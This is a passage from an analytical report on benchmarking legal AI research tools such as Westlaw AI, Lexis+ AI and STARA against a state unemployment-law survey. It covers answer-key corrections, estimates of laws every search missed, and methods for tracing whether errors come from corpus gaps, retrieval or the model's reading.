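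These percentages may not hold for the whole benchmark, because the team did not choose the questions at random and none of the five is about waivers, where the department's omissions were most common. Westlaw AI, which answered "yes" to most questions, may have been right about many waivers that the key marks as "no".

The 135 known corrections, though, can move a tool's score by at most 8.2 percentage points in either direction, because they affect 8.2% of the benchmark's questions. Each one changes a "no" in the key to a "yes", so a tool gains a correct answer if it answered "yes" and loses one if it answered "no". With these corrections, Westlaw AI's score would be between about 50% and 66%.

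The same calculation for Lexis+ AI gives a minimum of 56%, but its maximum is about 68% rather than the calculated 72%. Lexis+ AI had only 97 apparent false positives, so it can have been right on at most 97 of the 135 questions. It would lose credit on the other 38, for a net gain of 59 answers, or 3.6 points.

Two rough estimates fall within these ranges. One is based on the seven omissions that the team confirmed on the three sampled questions, of which Westlaw AI had found five and Lexis+ AI three. The other assumes that each tool found the omitted laws as often as it found those in the original key, which was 91% of the time for Westlaw AI and 29% for Lexis+ AI.

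| Assumption about the 135 omitted laws | Westlaw AI accuracy | Lexis+ AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found none | 50% | 56% |
| It found the same share as in the seven confirmed cases | 62% | 63% |
| It found the same share as in the original key | 65% | 61% |
| It found as many as possible | 66% | 68% |

Under the original answer key, Lexis+ AI was six points more accurate than Westlaw AI. With the corrections, the two might be tied or Westlaw AI might be ahead, so the test does not show which commercial tool is more accurate.

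On the corrected key, STARA still leads Lexis+ AI by at least 24 points and Westlaw AI by at least 26, slightly more than on the original key. Some of this lead comes from the method, because the team added a law to the key only if STARA had found it. Westlaw AI may have found others that STARA missed. But even if it had found all 135, it would match STARA only if more than 200 additional disputed answers were right, all of them on questions that STARA got wrong. Nearly half of its remaining apparent false positives would have to be right, compared with 13% in the sample.

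### Why a measured error rate is not a minimum

Further checking can raise or lower the error rate from an outside test. It may reveal mistakes the tester missed, such as Lexis+ AI's correct "yes" for New Hampshire with a citation that did not support it. It may also show that the answer key was wrong and some answers marked as errors were correct.

This holds only if the answer key is right. Suppose a tool disagrees with the key on a share *m* of yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on a share *k*. If the tool was right on every question the key got wrong, its true error rate is *m* − *k*. If it made the same mistake as the key on all of them, its true error rate is *m* + *k*. When *k* is larger than *m*, the lowest possible rate is *k* − *m*. STARA's measured error rate was 17%, and the 135 corrections make *k* 8.2%, so its true error rate could have been from about 9% to 25%. After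 the recheck, the error rate was 8%, which matches the low end apart from rounding.

The team rechecked only the questions on which STARA and the answer key disagreed, where a correction could raise STARA's score. It didn't check for mistakes that STARA and the key shared, and correcting those could only lower the score. STARA's 92% score may therefore be too high.

The original key has about 955 "no" answers. STARA's results contradicted 181 of them, and the remaining 770 or so, which both treated as "no", went unchecked. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that some of these states may have laws that every source overlooked. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that reviewing a tool's output cannot reveal such omissions because the output doesn't show what is missing, so the reviewer has to repeat the research.

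### Estimating what every search missed

Repeating all of it would defeat the purpose of the tool, but a random sample may be enough. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes how to estimate the share of relevant documents that a search found by checking samples of both the documents it returned and those it left out. A lawyer could apply this idea by researching a random 100 of the 770 shared "no" answers from scratch. If three turned out to be "yes", the estimate for all 770 would be about 23 missed laws, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 65.

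Capture-recapture takes less work because it uses existing searches. Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, trace it to population biology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by trapping repeatedly and noting which animals they catch again. Loe and Jensen apply the same idea to searches for academic papers.

Suppose one researcher finds 20 states with a certain law and another finds 15, and 12 states are on both lists. The first researcher found 12 of the second's 15 states, or 80%. If that is also the share of all such states that the first researcher found, the 20 states are 80% of the total, which is therefore 25. In general:

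estimated total = first count × second count ÷ number found by both

Together the two researchers found 23 different states, so they probably missed about two.

For self-employment assistance, the department found 10 states, STARA found 14, and nine were on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 14 ÷ 9, or about 15.6 states. The two lists together contain 15, which suggests that they missed at most one.

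The same method gives an estimate of how many laws both STARA and the department missed across the whole benchmark. STARA alone found 135 laws, the department alone found the 69 that STARA reportedly missed, and both found about 623. The estimate is therefore 135 × 69 ÷ 623, or about 15 laws. Using STARA's published recall of 0.87 instead of the count of 69 gives about 20. Either number would be only around 1% of the questions.

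That is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, which *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines as meaning that whether one searcher finds an item does not affect the other's chance of finding it. The paper warns that the method fails when some items are much harder to find than the rest, because both searchers will seem to have found nearly everything. In the example with 25 states, suppose five more have the law in wording so unusual that neither researcher could recognize it. Both lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still two missed states when the true number is seven. Unusual wording can defeat both a lawyer's keyword search and STARA's filter, so there are probably some statutes that neither would find.

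The estimated total can instead be too high when the searchers cover different kinds of law. The department's lawyers read regulations and STARA did not, so a rule found only in a regulation could never be on both lists. The smaller overlap raises the estimate. A tester should therefore compare searches of the same kinds of law.

The estimate also requires every counted item to be real. For alternative base periods, the department lists 38 states, Westlaw AI's raw answers give 49, and 37 appear in both, which produces an estimate of 38 × 49 ÷ 37, or about 50 states. The result is this high because a tool that answers "yes" for almost every state will overlap with nearly any list. Someone has to remove the false positives first, which the Stanford team found too expensive to do for Westlaw AI.

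With three or more searches, a tester can estimate how many laws they all missed by counting how many searches found each law. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes this approach for a group of reviewers who search for documents separately. In a common version of the estimator, the number of laws missed by every search is the square of the number found by exactly one search, divided by twice the number found by exactly two. If six states' laws were found by exactly one search and nine by exactly two, the estimate would be 36 ÷ 18, or two missed states. When some laws are harder to find than others, this estimate is better read as a minimum. It also does not identify the missing states, so someone would still have to find their laws in the codes to correct the key.

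## Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

Confirming that an answer is wrong does not show what caused the error. For example, Lexis+ AI failed to list Alabama among the states that can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. In 1997, decades before the Stanford test, the legislature passed the section that requires these deductions, the Code of Alabama's *Uncollected Food Stamp Overissuances* (2023).

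### How Lexis+ AI could have missed Alabama

The section may have been missing from the corpus. It would be easy to leave out because it is not where a reader would expect it. Alabama's unemployment compensation law is in chapter 4 of title 25, and so is the matching rule for child-support debts, as the Alabama Code's *Deduction of child support obligations; procedures; reimbursement for administrative costs* (2006) shows. The food-stamp rule is in chapter 11, "Directory of New Hires", which the legislature passed to comply with the federal welfare law of 1996, according to a statement of purpose on Justia. If LexisNexis had limited unemployment questions to chapter 4, the tool could not have found the rule.

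An outdated version in the corpus is unlikely to have caused this error, because the Code of Alabama's *Uncollected food stamp overissuances* (2016) already gives the same power, though to a "director" instead of a "secretary". Only a copy from before the 1997 act would lack the rule. If the law had been passed last year, an outdated copy would be a much more likely cause.

The search may have missed the section because the test question uses the program's current name, SNAP, while the section refers to "food stamp" debts and never mentions SNAP. Or the search may have found the section but ranked it too low, or the software may have cut it to keep the text for fifty states within the model's limit.

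The model may also have received the section and misjudged it. The deduction applies only if another agency has arranged to cover the administrative costs, and the model could have taken this to mean the power was not yet in effect. However, Lexis+ AI described the same condition in its entries for Maine and Vermont and listed both states anyway. The model may also have understood the section but left out Alabama while writing a long answer.

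Failures like these are common. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) catalogued most of them in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* after building three such systems. Their list includes missing content, a relevant document ranked too low, a document cut before it reaches the model, an answer the model fails to extract, and an incomplete answer.

Any of these causes would have given the user the same list, without Alabama. Readers have to infer from Alabama's absence that the state lacks the power, and models sometimes make the same kind of inference. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a system asked how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text did not cover fundraising, but the system answered that the company had raised nothing.

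### Splitting recall into its parts

The same problem affects the overall scores. Consider only the questions whose correct answer is "yes", and define four probabilities:

- *c* is the chance that the corpus contains the provision in its current version.
- *r* is the chance that the search passes the provision to the model, if the corpus contains it.
- *g* is the chance that the tool then answers "yes".
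- *u* is the chance that the tool answers "yes" when the provision has not reached the model.

Ranking and cutting are part of *r*, and dropping a state from the final list is part of *g*. A "yes" given without the provision may be a guess, a product of the model's training data, or an inference from a related law.

The provision reaches the model with probability *cr*, and the tool then answers "yes" with probability *g*. The provision fails to reach the model with probability 1 − *cr*, and the tool then answers "yes" with probability *u*. Adding the two cases gives:

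recall = *crg* + (1 − *cr*)*u*

Suppose Lexis+ AI never answers "yes" without the provision, so that *u* is zero. Its recall of 0.29 is then the product of the other three numbers, and very different tools would produce it:

- **Weak search:** the corpus is complete, but the search finds only 32% of the provisions, and the model reads 90% of those correctly (1 × 0.32 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29).
- **Gaps in the corpus:** the corpus contains only 36% of the provisions, but the search and the model each succeed 90% of the time (0.36 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29).
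- **Misreading:** the corpus and the search each succeed 90% of the time, but the model recognizes only 36% of the provisions it receives (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.36 ≈ 0.29).

Asking more questions of the same kind would measure recall more precisely but would not rule out any of the three explanations. The benchmark has about 692 questions whose recorded answer is "yes", so the measured recall of 0.29 has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points if the questions are independent. With a hundred times as many questions, the margin would shrink to about a third of a point. Statisticians call quantities like *c*, *r* and *g* "not identifiable" from such data.

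Coverage and retrieval are especially hard to separate because *c* and *r* appear in the formula only as the product *cr*. Even a tester who knew *g* and *u* exactly could calculate only *cr*, which is how often the provision reached the model. If *cr* were 36%, the corpus could be complete and the search poor, or the search could be perfect and the corpus missing nearly two-thirds of the provisions.

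Studies of systems whose workings are known disagree about whether search or the language model matters more, so they are a poor guide to what causes a commercial tool's errors. In a sample of 30 answers, Hariri and Ho found the right section among the top five results 93% of the time, but the systems answered only 77% of those questions correctly, so most of the errors came after the search. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) found that search mattered more, using 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Changing the search model moved average correctness from 74% to 94%, while changing the language model moved it by less than two points. Butler and Butler's company, Isaacus, makes the search model that did best, but the difference between search models is large.

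Both teams also assembled the corpus themselves, so we can learn little from their results about how often a commercial corpus lacks a law. Such gaps do occur. For *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built a collection of state statutes from Justia, and they warn that its coverage is incomplete.

### High recall does not prove good coverage

A tool that answers "yes" to every question has a recall of 1 even if its corpus is empty. In the formula, *c* is then 0 and *u* is 1. Westlaw AI's recall of 0.91 therefore does not show that its corpus contains most of the relevant laws.

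Some real models come close to this. Hariri and Ho asked three models the yes-or-no questions without giving them any statutes. Recall was 0.76 for GPT-4o mini, 0.67 for DeepSeek V3 and only 0.11 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models had nothing to search, so all of this recall came from *u*.

A model that is given documents can still answer without the right one. In one of the combinations Butler and Butler tested, 77 of 100 answers were correct, but the search had found the passage labeled as the source for only 52 of the questions. At least 25 answers were therefore correct without that passage, though other retrieved passages may have supported some of them.

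*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured how often three commercial RAG products answered questions without support from their documents. The researchers gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it the same 1,000 factual questions three times. The documents could not answer 18 of the questions, so each product had 54 chances to answer without a source. CustomGPT.ai's product did so 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%. Of the Google product's 53 unsupported answers, 33 were factually correct, so an ordinary accuracy score would have counted them in its favor. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and their product's lead over OpenAI's is within the margin of error, but Google's result is far outside it.

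These open questions are much harder to get right by luck than yes-or-no questions. Afane and colleagues also asked Westlaw AI 24 yes-or-no questions about whether states exclude certain public positions from unemployment insurance. It answered "yes" to all 24, whether the question covered every state or only a few. Seven of those answers were wrong, so its consistency was not evidence of a thorough search.

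### Correcting for guesses

Researchers who study perception have a standard way to discount lucky guesses. Someone who reports seeing a faint light on half of the trials with no light is probably guessing on some of the other trials too. Applied to legal surveys, the false positive rate is the share of states without a law for which the tool answers "yes", and the correction is:

corrected recall = (recall − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

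The rate was about 10% for Lexis+ AI and 19% for STARA. Westlaw AI's scores imply a rate of about 66%, after allowing for the questions it apparently never received. The table also includes the two models that had high recall without any statutes, with false positive rates calculated from their published scores. The last column shows a different correction, explained below.

| System | Recall | False positive rate | Corrected recall | Recall minus false positive rate |
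|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| STARA | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, no statutes | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3, no statutes | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The corrected recall depends on the assumption that *u* equals the false positive rate, meaning that when the provision has not reached the model, the tool is as likely to answer "yes" for a state that has the law as for one that lacks it. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a vision study that uses the same formula, notes that researchers usually justify the formula by treating guessing as an independent process.

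If the assumption held, the false positive rate could replace *u* in the recall formula, giving a corrected recall of *cr*(*g* − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u*). This equals *cr*, the share of provisions that reached the model, when the model recognizes every provision it receives, and is lower when it misses some. The share that reached the model would therefore be at least as high as the corrected recall, so at least 74% of the provisions would have to be in Westlaw AI's corpus.

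But the models without statutes show that the assumption can fail. They received no provisions, so their corrected recall should be zero. Gemini 1.5 Flash's was, but the other two scored about a quarter, slightly more than Lexis+ AI. Those two were more likely to answer "yes" for states that had the law than for states that didn't, probably because they remembered some of it from training. A search tool could also score above zero without finding the right provision, because states that allow one kind of deduction may be more likely to have similar laws that the tool mistakes for the right one. Mistakes in the answer key can also distort the correction, since some answers counted as false positives were correct.

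*Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* describes a model of memory tests in which a person who knows the answer can recognize both familiar and new items, and otherwise guesses. Under this model, the share of items the person knows is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Applied to a legal survey, the model assumes that a tool can sometimes establish that a state lacks a law, whereas the standard correction treats every correct "no" as a failure to guess "yes". Replacing the standard correction with this model lowers Westlaw AI's score from 0.74 to 0.25 on the same data, close to Lexis+ AI's 0.19.

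An experiment on mice shows that the standard correction for guessing can leave much of the bias in place. LaMagna, Umino and Solessio (2024), in *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, trained seven mice to report whether they had seen a dim flash. After the correction, estimates of the faintest light each mouse could detect still depended strongly on how readily it reported a flash, and they varied more than 13-fold. Using a measure called *d′* removed this dependence and cut the variation to about sixfold. *d′* is the distance between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after both are converted to positions on a bell curve.

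The scores in the table give a *d′* of about 0.9 for Westlaw AI, 0.7 for Lexis+ AI and 2.0 for STARA. The two commercial tools may be about equally good at telling states with a law from states without it, and much of the gap between their recalls of 0.91 and 0.29 may come from how readily each answers "yes". But *d′* depends on assumptions about how the evidence is distributed, and it does not separate gaps in coverage from failures of retrieval.

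### Is it "impossible to determine" the cause?

Afane and colleagues write that the undisclosed databases and search algorithms make it "impossible to determine" whether errors come from incomplete coverage or flawed retrieval. The formula supports this claim for the overall scores. Yet elsewhere they attribute Lexis+ AI's omissions to "conservative retrieval" and to favoring speed over completeness. Both are reasonable guesses, but gaps in the corpus would produce the same low recall with few false positives.

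Some wrong answers include enough explanation to locate the mistake. Asked whether Wisconsin calculates benefits from wages in several quarters, Lexis+ AI correctly described a formula based on the single quarter with the highest earnings, but then wrongly concluded that this method "incorporates multiple quarters".

Westlaw AI made a similar mistake about Kentucky. It described an "extended base period" for people with job-related injuries and answered that the state therefore has an alternative base period for anyone who has not earned enough. For Tennessee, it cited a real section on tax rates for a 120-day deadline on voluntary contributions, but that section contains no such deadline. The deadline may have come from the prompt, because the tool's answer for Virginia mentions "this 120-day deadline" but also states that the statutes provided do not include it. Either way, the error occurred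 when the model wrote the answer.

These examples are all false positives, which are easier to diagnose than omissions. If a state has no such law, the tool's error cannot come from the law being absent from the corpus or missed by the search. A missing text can still contribute, for example when the corpus lacks the act that repealed an old rule.

The causes of errors are probably harder to trace in Lexis+ AI than in Westlaw AI. About 91% of Westlaw AI's errors were false positives, so a reviewer with enough time could probably trace many of them to misreading. About five-sixths of Lexis+ AI's errors were omissions, which leave a reviewer little or nothing to examine.

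For New Hampshire, Lexis+ AI omitted the state's deduction law and cited an irrelevant statute, which it correctly identified as not addressing food-stamp debts. The deduction law therefore probably never reached the model, so misreading is an unlikely cause of the error. The law could have been missing from the corpus, or the search could have failed to find it.

The tool cited Alabama sections 25-4-54 and 25-4-76 in a wrong answer to another question. Its corpus therefore probably includes at least part of the state's unemployment chapter, but this does not show whether it includes chapter 11. Further targeted queries could narrow the possibilities.

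A tool's explanation is also not a record of what its software did, and even a complete record can mislead. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) inserted faults into a system that searches and reasons in several rounds, then tested whether diagnostic methods could find the faulty round from the complete record. When the fault was in the second or third round, two of the methods, including one that used a language model as a judge, identified the right round in only 25% to 48% of failures in one set of runs. Later searches can hide or repair an early mistake. If a commercial survey tool works in rounds, its final answer will be an even poorer guide than the complete record to where an error began.

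### Does a buyer need to know the cause?

A law firm choosing a survey tool might reasonably object that the cause of a wrong answer doesn't matter, because the firm wants to know how often the tool is wrong and the test measures that directly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly argues for testing AI systems through their outputs, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. An audit of a vendor's database could miss a fault that appears only when all the parts work together.

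For some decisions, the cause of the errors does not matter. Lexis+ AI's recall of 0.29 on unemployment law is reason enough not to treat a state's absence from its list as proof that the state has no such law. But most buyers will keep using a tool alongside their own checks, and they need to know the cause to decide which checks are worth making.

If the corpus lacks the law, rewording the question will not help, and the lawyer has to search the state's official code or another database. If the search is at fault, rewording the question or asking about fewer states at once may help. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, its accuracy on 24 answers rose from 66% to 83%. If the model misreads what it finds, the lawyer should read the retrieved sections and ignore the summaries.

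The cause also affects whether the score applies to other areas of law. Suppose a firm wants to use Lexis+ AI for landlord-tenant law, and the tool's corpus is complete in that area. If gaps in the corpus explain its low recall on unemployment law, the formula predicts that recall will rise from 0.29 to 0.81. If weak search explains it, and the search is just as weak on landlord-tenant law, recall will stay at 0.29. The firm cannot tell which to expect from the error rate on the unemployment test.

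Vendors face the same uncertainty when choosing what to repair, because a repair helps only if it addresses the right fault. The table shows how a recall of 0.29 would change under each of the three explanations if the vendor made one part perfect and left the others unchanged.

| Actual cause | Recall with a complete corpus | Recall with perfect search | Recall with perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
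| Weak search | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Gaps in the corpus | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Misreading | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that retrieval and generation failures "are fixed by different people with different tools", so a company should find the cause before it retrains a model or rewrites a prompt. A repair aimed at the wrong cause can achieve little. Zheng and colleagues found that giving a small language model the ideal passage improved its results on bar exam questions by only 20%. They calculate that a 10% improvement in search could therefore improve its answers by at most about 2%.

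Only the vendor can look inside its system to find the fault. If LexisNexis announced that it had added thousands of missing provisions, a customer who knew only the old recall of 0.29 could not tell whether the tool would improve a lot or hardly at all.

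## How errors are traced when the corpus and the search are open

A tester who has the corpus and can watch the search can usually find out why a tool missed a law. The tester looks for the provision in the corpus, looks for it among the passages the model received, and gives it to the model by hand.

### Checking one wrong answer

Suppose an open system made the same mistake as Lexis+ AI and left Alabama off its list of states that can deduct food-stamp debts. The tester would search the corpus for section 25-11-14 and compare the text with the version in force, because the file may hold an old version or the software may have lost a subsection when it split the statutory code.

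If the corpus contains the statutory section, the tester checks whether the search passed it to the model. If the search did not, the record should show whether a filter, the ranking or a length limit removed the section.

The tester then pastes the section into the model's input and asks the same question again, changing nothing else. Researchers call this an "oracle" test because it imitates a perfect search. If the model still answers "no" with Alabama's section in its input, a better search would not have fixed the answer. The test is useful even after the tester has found a fault in the search, since a system can have two faults.

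| Current provision in the corpus? | Did it reach the model? | Answer when supplied by hand | What this points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Right | Gap in coverage |
| No | No | Wrong | Gap in coverage, and misreading |
| Yes | No | Right | Failed retrieval |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Failed retrieval, and misreading |
| Yes | Yes | Right when supplied alone | Distraction by other passages |
| Yes | Yes | Wrong | Misreading, or missing context |

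To find out whether the model misread the section or lacked context, the tester can add the definitions and cross-references that the section depends on. If the answer is then correct, the software had given the model too little of the law. Models can answer the same input differently on different runs, so each test needs several runs.

When the model wrongly answers "yes", there is no right passage for the tester to look for. The tester can instead remove the passage the model relied on and see whether the answer changes, then check whether the corpus is missing a repeal or a definition that would have corrected the answer.

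A log has to record enough for someone to repeat these checks later:

- which copy of the corpus the system searched, and its date
- the user's question and the searches that the software made from it
- the filter, and the rank of each passage that got through it
- the exact text that the model received, after any cutting
- the model's version, settings and full reply.

The full reply can show whether the model identified Alabama's law before the software dropped the state from the final list. If a tester runs the checks on every question whose answer is "yes", counts can replace the unknown probabilities in the recall formula.

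### How STARA reads a code

*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes the STARA software in enough detail to show what tracing an error would involve. STARA splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units and records each unit's place in the hierarchy. It then joins short units and divides long ones to get pieces of about 1,000 words. In the team's experiments, pieces under 100 words often lacked context, and pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for the model to process reliably.

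STARA attaches up to four things to each piece of statutory text: the headings above it, definitions of its terms, the opening words of any sentence it continues, and later text that modifies it. For example, one paragraph of the US Code contains only the phrase "any efficiencies or cost savings" and some detail about moving agencies into "the Corporation". The added context shows that the paragraph is one item in a reorganization plan the President had to send to Congress, and that the Corporation is the US International Development Finance Corporation. An ordinary RAG system might supply only the neighboring paragraphs, which explain neither point.

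To run a search, the user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into step-by-step criteria. A keyword filter narrows the corpus to several thousand candidates, which a second model evaluates. In the 2025 tests, the second model was Meta's Llama 3.3.

The user gets a report of the provisions the model accepted and rejected, with its reasons. The rejections make omissions much easier to trace. If a missed law is among them, the model misjudged it. Otherwise, either the filter removed it or the corpus lacked it, and anyone with access to both can find out which.

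Surani and colleagues compared STARA with three lists that people had compiled.

| Task | Provisions on the existing list | New provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that agencies must make to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| San Francisco city commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The precision figures come from random samples of 50 results per task, so the 0.94 could be anything from about 0.84 to 0.98. The recall figures are probably too high. The team checked the items STARA had missed and removed those they judged irrelevant from the list, which could only raise STARA's score. The compilers of the federal crimes list had also searched for typical phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", which a keyword filter is likely to catch too. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that the list and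 the filter may therefore have missed the same crimes.

They also rebuilt the system in stages to see what each part contributed to the search for federal crimes. Recall was at least 98% at every stage, even when the model received only the raw text and basic instructions. Better instructions raised precision from 0.58 to 0.76, and adding the opening words and later modifications of each sentence raised it to 0.96. On this task, the main difficulty was distinguishing crimes from similar provisions such as civil penalties, and the added context helped the model do so.

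### STARA's 69 missed laws

STARA's recall was lower on unemployment law, at 87%. Afane and colleagues report that it missed 69 laws, 24 of them on two questions. One was whether a claimant may look only for part-time work. The other was whether a state covers more nonprofit organizations than federal law requires. Federal law requires states to cover those with at least four workers in 20 weeks of a year.

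States word these rules differently, so Afane and colleagues conclude that the keyword filters sometimes removed the relevant provisions before they reached the model. They infer this from the pattern of misses and do not report tracing each law through the system. A cluster of misses on one question is weak evidence of a faulty filter, because a model that misinterprets the question will also get it wrong for many states, as Westlaw AI did with food-stamp debts.

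Afane and colleagues print the filter for the nonprofit question in an appendix. A provision passes if it contains a general term such as "employ", "service" or "benefit" and at least one of about forty more specific patterns, which include "religious", "charitable", "educational", "church" and "one or more". The filter would remove a law extending unemployment insurance to a charity with a single employee only if the law matched none of these patterns. The filter does not match "non-profit" with a hyphen, but a law with that spelling would probably match another pattern. STARA's model may therefore have received many of these laws and failed to identify that they go further than the federal rule. The appendix does not include the filter for part-time work, so outsiders can't check it.

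Some of the part-time misses have another cause, because Utah, Oregon and Nevada set their rules outside the statutes. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the codes STARA covers, which include the statutes of all fifty states but no state regulations. If those three states are among the 24 misses, the filter cannot have caused all of them. But the list gives no dates, so it would not help anyone find an error caused by an outdated statute.

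The other 45 misses are spread over 38 questions. On the question about voluntary employer contributions, STARA missed Louisiana, New Mexico, New York and Michigan. Westlaw AI also missed New York and Michigan, although it works differently and answered "yes" far more often. The laws of those two states may be unusually hard to recognize, or the Labor Department may have listed the states by mistake. To find out, someone would first have to locate the two provisions in the state codes.

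For each of the 69 misses, a complete trace would give the missed law's citation, confirm that STARA's copy of the code contained the law, and test whether the filter let it through. If the filter did, the trace would quote the model's reason for rejecting the law. STARA's reports should already contain those reasons, so most of the work would be finding the citations, which the department's tables omit. STARA can also run without a filter, so the team could rerun the missed questions that way. If a law then appeared in the results, the filter was probably at fault.

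Afane and colleagues could not see the corpus or search results of Lexis+ AI, so they could not trace why it missed 20 states on voluntary contributions.

Surani and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys for a list of all federal crimes. In the best of three attempts, it found 7% of those already known, though this was a harsh test for a tool designed to compare jurisdictions. The tool also cited 121 provisions that do not exist. Those errors almost certainly arose when the model wrote its answer, because a search cannot return a law that was never written. The cause of the omissions cannot be inferred in the same way.

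### Whether search or reading matters more

Researchers can find out which part of a system limits its overall performance by replacing one part and keeping the others the same. Butler and Butler did this by testing every combination of three search models and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a corpus of 4,876 passages from a reference book on Victorian criminal law. The table shows the average for each search model.

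| Search model | Found the labeled passage | Correct answers | Answers supported by the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | 86% | 94% | 96% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 52% | 76.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 53% | 74% | 87% |

The choice of language model made so little difference to correctness that the difference could be chance. It did affect how often answers went beyond the retrieved text, but only when the search was poor. With the OpenAI and Google search models, GPT-5.2 gave unsupported answers 9 or 10 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Kanon 2, there was no detectable difference. A poor search can therefore cause errors that look like fabrication by the language model.

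Butler and Butler classify every unsupported answer as a hallucination, whether or not the search found the right passage. A tester who checks the search first would classify many of the same errors as retrieval failures, so two studies could report different causes for identical mistakes.

Their conclusion that search affects performance most also depends on what they tested. They wrote each question to depend on one passage and share as few words with it as possible, which makes the search harder. Both language models were among the best available, so there was little room for a difference between them. Their company sponsored the benchmark and sells the winning search model. They disclose this and have published their data and code, so others can repeat the test.

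On unemployment law, the choice of language model affected accuracy more than the choice of search method. When Hariri and Ho kept OpenAI's search model and changed the language model, accuracy ranged from 60% with Llama 3.1 to 70% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they kept GPT-4o mini and changed the search method, it ranged from 60% to 65%. Their search had an easier task and rarely missed the right section in their small hand-checked sample, so most of the difficulty was in the language model's part of the work.

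In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) ran an oracle test of three language models on 532 questions about Canadian case law. The models first answered from whatever the search found, then with the search limited to the court decisions that legal experts had used. Accuracy rose from 42–49% to 58–63%.

Better retrieval helped, but a large gap remained even with the right decisions. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which measures the share of statements in an answer that the expert's answer supports, so a long answer can lose points for true statements that the expert left out. The models' answers were long, averaging between about 6,000 and 15,000 characters.

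Zhao and colleagues did not find the same advantage for Kanon 2. Its best setup retrieved 41% of the relevant decisions in its top ten results, compared with 46% for Google's newer Gemini Embedding 2. The setups also used different search techniques, so this is not a direct comparison of the models, but it suggests that Kanon 2's large lead in Victoria may not carry over to other legal texts.

Their study also shows how an incomplete answer key can distort a trace. Many court decisions may support the same legal point, and when experts reviewed the results for 30 questions, they found that some decisions scored as irrelevant were relevant. A tester who looks only for the expected passage would record a retrieval failure even when the search had found another relevant decision. The problem is smaller for statutes because one section often settles the question, but a rule may still appear in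 more than one place.

The results differ because the bottleneck depends on the corpus, the questions and the models, so a developer has to run these tests on each system.

### Agents that search repeatedly

Newer legal research systems often work as agents, with the model writing a search, reading some of the results and deciding whether to search again. This makes search errors harder to separate from reading errors, because a weak model may choose poor search terms as well as misread the results.

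*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models the same tools for searching the web and case law, and asked them 413 questions about US law. An answer counted as correct only if its citations were valid and it met every requirement set by the lawyers who wrote the question. Scores ranged from 12.6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. With the same search tools, changing the model therefore changed the score by up to 30 points, compared with less than two points in Butler and Butler's test. The models varied more in ability than those in Butler and Butler's test, but they also chose what to search for and what to read.

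Without any tools, the models' scores fell by an average of 22.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped to 8.7%. Access to legal sources was therefore essential, but searching more did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 turns per question and scored 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 took about 12, the fewest of any model.

Tracing an agent's error also requires checking whether it opened the right page, because a search may list that page without the agent opening it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), a study of agents that answer general questions, traces five failed runs by hand. In three, the right page never appeared in the search results. In another, three of the four right pages appeared, but the agent opened a different page. In the last, the agent read a passage containing the answer and still got it wrong. If a log recorded only the pages the agent opened, the second kind of failure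 would look like a failed search.

An oracle test can also mislead if the tester changes more than the evidence. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), accuracy on general questions rose from 59.5% to 87.5% when a model received the right evidence directly. But GPT-4o wrote the answers in the oracle test in place of the agents' own models, so the 28-point gain combines the effects of better evidence and a different model, as stated in the study. Some answers marked wrong were correct but in the wrong format, so a tester should rule out formatting errors before blaming the model's reasoning.

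*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines every step an agent takes to answer questions about Chinese law. It separates errors about the law, such as overlooking an exception, from errors of process, such as misreading a search result. It also reports cases where an agent reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

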